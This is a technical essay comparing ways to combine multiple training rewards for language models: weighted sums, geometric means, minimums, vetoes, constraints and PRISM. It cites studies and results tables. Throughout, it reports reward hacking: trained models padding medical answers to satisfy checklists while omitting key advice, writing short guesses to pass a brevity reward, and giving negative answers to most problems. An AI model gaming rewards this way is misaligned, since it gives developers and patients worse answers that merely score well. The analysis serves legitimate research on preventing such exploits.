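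### How effective weights drift during training

The exchange rates between rewards change when developers re-estimate the standard deviations during training, because a yes-or-no reward with assigned weight w and success rate p has an effective weight of w / √(p(1 − p)). This effective weight falls as the success rate rises to 50%, then increases as the success rate rises further.

The table follows a hypothetical run in which the rewards have equal weights and the standard deviations are computed over the whole batch. It assumes that the rewards are uncorrelated and the prompts are equally difficult. The last column shows what would happen if a format success were always worth exactly one correct answer.

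| Correct | Right format | Correct answers worth one format success, z-scores | Format's share of the variance, fixed one-to-one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.8 | 61% |
| 30% | 90% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 40% | 99% | 4.9 | 4% |

With z-scores, format's share of the variance stays at 50% throughout, but by the end one format error lowers the total reward as much as five wrong answers. If a format error always counts for the same number of wrong answers instead, format gradually loses influence as the model masters it. Developers can keep either this ratio or format's share of the update constant, but not both, unless the spreads of the two scores happen to change in proportion.

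Keeping the exchange rate at its starting value under z-scores would require lowering the stated weight on format from 1 to 0.2 by the last row. Modest cuts to the length weight probably had little effect in GDPO's mathematics experiments for the same reason.

Drift can also help the harder reward. If the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 5%, the standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it more than doubles the value of each correct answer. This pushes the policy back towards solving problems, as long as some correct answers remain.

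Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate variance using the beliefs a person starts with, because updating the scale as the person learns could lead to choices that the person already expects to regret. The closest equivalent in training is to freeze the statistics used for rescaling, but then the starting model determines how much a point of each reward is worth relative to the others for the whole run. Developers can avoid this by deciding those values themselves and setting the weights to match. However, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can still cancel a small weight when every answer in the group is wrong.

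## Do rules that limit trade-offs make an easy reward harder to exploit?

In a weighted sum, a high score on one reward makes up for a low score on another. Decision analysts call this *compensation*. Changing the weights changes only how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another. Other ways of combining rewards limit compensation or rule it out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how compensation can damage medical advice. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on checklists. A judge model marked whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training raised the checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared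 after 2,165 characters.

The researchers also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore leave out the most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher.

### What each rule pays

Suppose correctness and brevity are both scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the value of four combinations, with correctness first. For the cap and the floor, the scores are the policy's averages, because constraints usually apply to the whole policy rather than to single responses.

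| Rule | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Veto: arithmetic mean, but 0 if correctness is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Floor: maximize brevity, with correctness at least 0.5 | Not allowed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cap: maximize correctness, with brevity at most 0.5 | Not allowed | 1 | 0.5 | Not allowed |

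The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It allows some compensation, since (0.25, 1) scores 0.5, the same as (0.5, 0.5). The minimum allows no compensation and gives (0.25, 1) a score of 0.25. With yes-or-no rewards the two rules are identical, because both give credit only to responses that earn every reward. The cap excludes even the ideal policy, so it is better suited to a reward that becomes misleading at high values than to one that is valid but easy.

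These rules depend on scaling in different ways. The geometric mean needs each reward to have a meaningful zero, but the rewards don't need a common unit. For example, a response that scores 0.9 on one reward and 0.1 on brevity has a lower geometric mean than a response that scores 0.4 on both. Multiplying every brevity score by ten keeps that order, because it multiplies both means by the same amount, but adding 1 to every brevity score reverses it, because 0.9 × 1.1 is more than 0.4 × 1.4. The scores must also be non-negative, so developers can't simply multiply z-scores, where −1 times −1 would count as a success.

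Comparing responses by their lowest reward only makes sense if the rewards share a zero and a unit. Multiplying brevity by ten changes the two responses' scores from (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 1) and (0.4, 4), so the first response now has the higher minimum. A badly calibrated reward can also determine the minimum on its own. The strict writing judge from earlier never gives a score above 0.6, so raising correctness from 0.6 to 1 can't increase the minimum.

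Changing a reward's scale doesn't affect which responses or policies pass a veto or constraint, as long as the developers convert the threshold to the new scale. If the rule still adds some scores together, their scales still affect how much of one makes up for a loss in another.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, education and income, using min-max scaling with the same limits for every country. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched the index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that a strong result on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a weak one on another.

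Zimbabwe shows how much the new formula depended on the floor, the income level that scores zero. Its annual income per person was $176, just above the floor of $163, so its income score was about 0.01. Its scores for life expectancy and education were about 0.43 and 0.52. The arithmetic mean of the three would have been 0.32, but the geometric mean was 0.14. The geometric mean would have been 0.26 with a floor of $100, which the agency adopted a year later.

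In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion criticized the change because the new formula put very little value on longer lives in poor countries. A poor country with falling life expectancy could still move up through slight economic growth. On the 2010 figures, an extra year of life expectancy offset a loss of about 50 cents in annual income, or 0.3%, in Zimbabwe and about $4,500, or 9.5%, in the United States. With an arithmetic mean and the same limits, it would have offset about 10% of income in both countries.

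Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who had worked on the new index, replied that it measures people's capabilities and that its trade-offs aren't prices for human life. But Ravallion's calculation shows that a geometric mean still has exchange rates, and that they become extreme when one score is close to zero. The same would happen with rewards. Raising a format score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases its geometric mean with correctness by 41%, so training would strongly push a policy that rarely uses the right format to improve its format first.

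### Adding logarithms as a soft "and"

Multiplying learned preference scores makes no sense, because their zero is arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solved this by comparing each score r with the score r_ref of a reference response:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so u is the logarithm of PAR's reward, which is the predicted probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if judgments of each property are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every property.

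Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores both total 4.39 points above the references. Their chances of beating the reference on both are 81% and 45%, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response.

For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and found that the transformed sum gave larger improvements than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty. The transformation also helped with a single reward, so part of the improvement probably came from flattening high scores rather than from requiring responses to score well on both rewards.

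The log-sigmoid stops acting as an "and" when the rewards are yes-or-no. In a later test, Li and colleagues applied it to correctness and brevity, with settings that turn a pass into −0.13 and a failure into −2.13. A response then totals about −4.25 if it earns neither reward, −2.25 if it earns one and −0.25 if it earns both. Because these steps are equal, GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as for a plain sum. With the brevity reward, accuracy ended at 0.200, compared with 0.207 for the sum, and the model again wrote short guesses.

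The same thing happens whenever developers transform each yes-or-no reward separately and then add the results. For example, they might train on the logarithm of the geometric mean, with a small constant added to each score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This ranks responses exactly as the geometric mean of the adjusted scores does, but under GRPO it works like a plain sum.

### Criteria that must hold together

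*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits trade-offs by dividing each checklist into two to five groups of criteria, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the full method, ProRubric, each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

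Grouping criteria changes how much the policy gains from improving each one. Suppose a group has one hard criterion, which the policy meets 10% of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 90% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, a small increase in the chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance of meeting the other two, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each easy one. With an equally weighted sum, the same improvement would raise the expected reward equally for all three.

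The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. The physician score uses the separate criteria described above.

| Training reward | Physician score | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
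| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused part of the loss. But it doesn't show that a reward must require every criterion to be met, because partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well. In all of these alternatives, no criterion earns points by itself.

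ProRubric still lost 17 points, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The loss is consistent with the fact that a high score in one group can still compensate for a low score in another. Merging everything into one group prevents this, but in about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response then received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those sets.

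The problem also depends on the content of the criteria. With a weighted sum, the equivalent of the physician score fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

### When joint success is rare

Li and colleagues' theorem about easy rewards does not apply to the minimum or the product, because these "and" rules give a score of zero when a response earns only one of two yes-or-no rewards. In the theorem's simple model, however, a guess earns both rewards as often as a worked solution does. An "and" rule therefore gives them the same average score, and whichever is more common at the start becomes dominant. If no response can earn both rewards, the policy never changes.

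In practice, guesses and solutions don't earn both rewards equally often. The table shows how the minimum performed on the four-billion-parameter Qwen model in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The second column gives the share of responses that were both correct and under 200 tokens.

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Correct and short | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share of negative answers |
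|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the brevity reward, the minimum led to the same nine-token guesses as the plain sum. These guesses were correct about 20% of the time, far more often than the untrained model was correct in under 200 tokens. The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short, yet the gated reward produced more of them. This is probably because gating also rewards long correct answers, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

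When the easy reward went to negative answers, the minimum could be above zero only on the 5% or so of problems whose correct answer was negative. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned slowly and reached a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone. The larger model learned to give negative answers to most problems. The reward didn't discourage this, because on the other problems a wrong negative answer and a correct positive one both earned zero.

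An "and" rule also gives no signal in many groups when success is rare. If 2% of responses earn both rewards, 85% of groups of eight contain no such response.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared training on the sum of rewards with training on their product, with mixed results. They trained models to answer science questions correctly and in a set format. On the difficult GPQA benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave correct answers in the right format 10.5% of the time before training, 21.2% after training on the sum and 11.2% after training on the product. This fits the idea that the product gives too little signal. But a DeepSeek model of similar size did better with the product (9.6%) than with the sum (6.3%), even though it had never used the format on the test questions before training.

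The product also did better than the sum in tool calling. It raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 88.2% and accuracy on one of two measures from 27.8% to 33.7%. The other accuracy measure hardly changed.

### Vetoing known exploits

A veto can target one exploit without changing the other rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on a learned preference reward, a reward for including what the prompt asked for, and a penalty for unwanted additions. They converted each to z-scores before adding them. After inspecting 205 failures, they built detectors for two exploits: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism in images meant to look like drawings.

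If a detector fires, the veto replaces a positive preference z-score with zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. An image with +2.0 for preference and +0.5 for following the prompt would drop from a total of 2.5 to 0.5. There is no extra reward for avoiding the exploit, so the detectors don't become another reward to maximize.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's, for two preference rewards. Arena's reward model learned from about five million human votes, and PickScore is publicly available.

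| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as another reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the "none" and "veto" models' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto was much better than adding the detectors as another reward, but no better overall than leaving the detectors out. It did change why images won, with 9% of wins for clean text and 16% for following the prompt, compared with 3% and 9% without the veto. Averaging the two models' weights combined some of their strengths. All the results come from single training runs, and the veto covers only exploits that the developers had already found.

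The penalty for additions worked better when it applied only to prompts that called for strict adherence. Limiting it this way raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena reward model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. The penalty also removed background details that suited more open-ended requests when it applied to every prompt.

### Caps and floors

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate measure of text quality rose and then fell. They call the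 turning point the *proxy point*.

The two proxy points can't be set independently. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores from several runs and found that the best pair of values differed from the two separate turning points. They attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards.

The method turns the reward weights into Lagrange multipliers, which are adjusted during training. With a floor, the weight on a reward rises while the reward's average is below the threshold and falls once the average is above it. The weight cannot fall below zero, so training on something else may still raise the reward past its proxy point. An equality constraint can push it back down. These versions mainly aim to stay close to the starting model, which discourages any change not needed to reach the thresholds.

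Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the quality scores. However, developers need a trusted measure of quality to find the thresholds, and usually several training runs, although the paper also describes a search method that needs only one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the approach as a baseline, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and keeping the most cautious result. It used only one learned reward, so it couldn't test how constraints balance several.

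Proxy points are less useful for a valid but easy reward. A token counter measures length accurately at any value, so the threshold has to be based on the harm to correctness. Li and colleagues' constraint failed in a setting of this kind, but it set a minimum for the easy reward rather than a maximum. Even a minimum for correctness would let a policy offset failures on some prompts with successes on others. A policy could meet a 50% minimum by solving the easier half of the problems and guessing on the rest.

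### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues' own method, PRISM, trains a separate version of the policy for each reward and combines the versions when the model writes. They share one network, and each has its own learned prefix, a set of numbers placed after the prompt. Another prefix learns to produce failures. At each step, the network computes every version's logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token, and combines them:

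combined logits = Σ αₖ × (logits for reward k) − γ × (logits for failures)

The weights αₖ add up to 1 + γ. In one experiment with three rewards, they were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, with γ = 0.05. Developers can change the weights after training, and raising the weight for correctness, format or length improved the matching measure.

The failure version limits how much a high advantage on one reward can make up for a low one on another. PRISM passes a response's advantage on each reward through a sigmoid and takes the geometric mean of the outputs. A response with advantages of +2 and −2 gets 0.32, while one with two zeros gets 0.50, so the uneven response counts as more of a failure. An arithmetic mean of the sigmoid outputs would give both 0.50. In tool calling, replacing the geometric mean rule with an average of the advantages lowered accuracy on one measure from 36.2% to 33.9%.

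But PRISM still involves a sum. The paper shows that if every version reaches its ideal solution, the combined policy maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards minus the failure penalty, while staying close to a reference policy. Only the penalty limits how much a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another, so any further benefit must come from training the versions separately.

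The table shows the share of science answers that were both correct and well formatted, first on ScienceQA and then on GPQA.

| Method | DeepSeek, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 54.0%, 6.3% | 76.3%, 21.2% | 83.6%, 27.5% |
| Product | 55.4%, 9.6% | 74.3%, 11.2% | 84.0%, 24.1% |
| GDPO | 58.0%, 8.7% | 76.3%, 21.4% | 82.8%, 26.8% |
| PRISM | 68.5%, 28.4% | 76.5%, 25.7% | 84.1%, 28.6% |

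PRISM was best in every column, but its lead was large only for the DeepSeek model, and most of that lead came from formatting. On GPQA, that model gave correctly formatted answers 81.3% of the time with PRISM and 27.7% with the product, while its accuracy was 33.0% and 30.8%, respectively. Unlike the original GDPO, the baseline version normalizes the summed advantages within each group instead of across the batch.

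The paper overstates PRISM's overall score on the smaller Qwen model. It reports 71.3, but the scores it lists for that model average 65.9, which reduces PRISM's lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6.

PRISM's computation and memory use grow with the number of rewards plus one, in both training and use. None of its tests included a reward as easy to exploit as Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens. With such a reward, the version trained on brevity alone would probably learn to write bare guesses, and the combined model would have to outweigh that version at every token.
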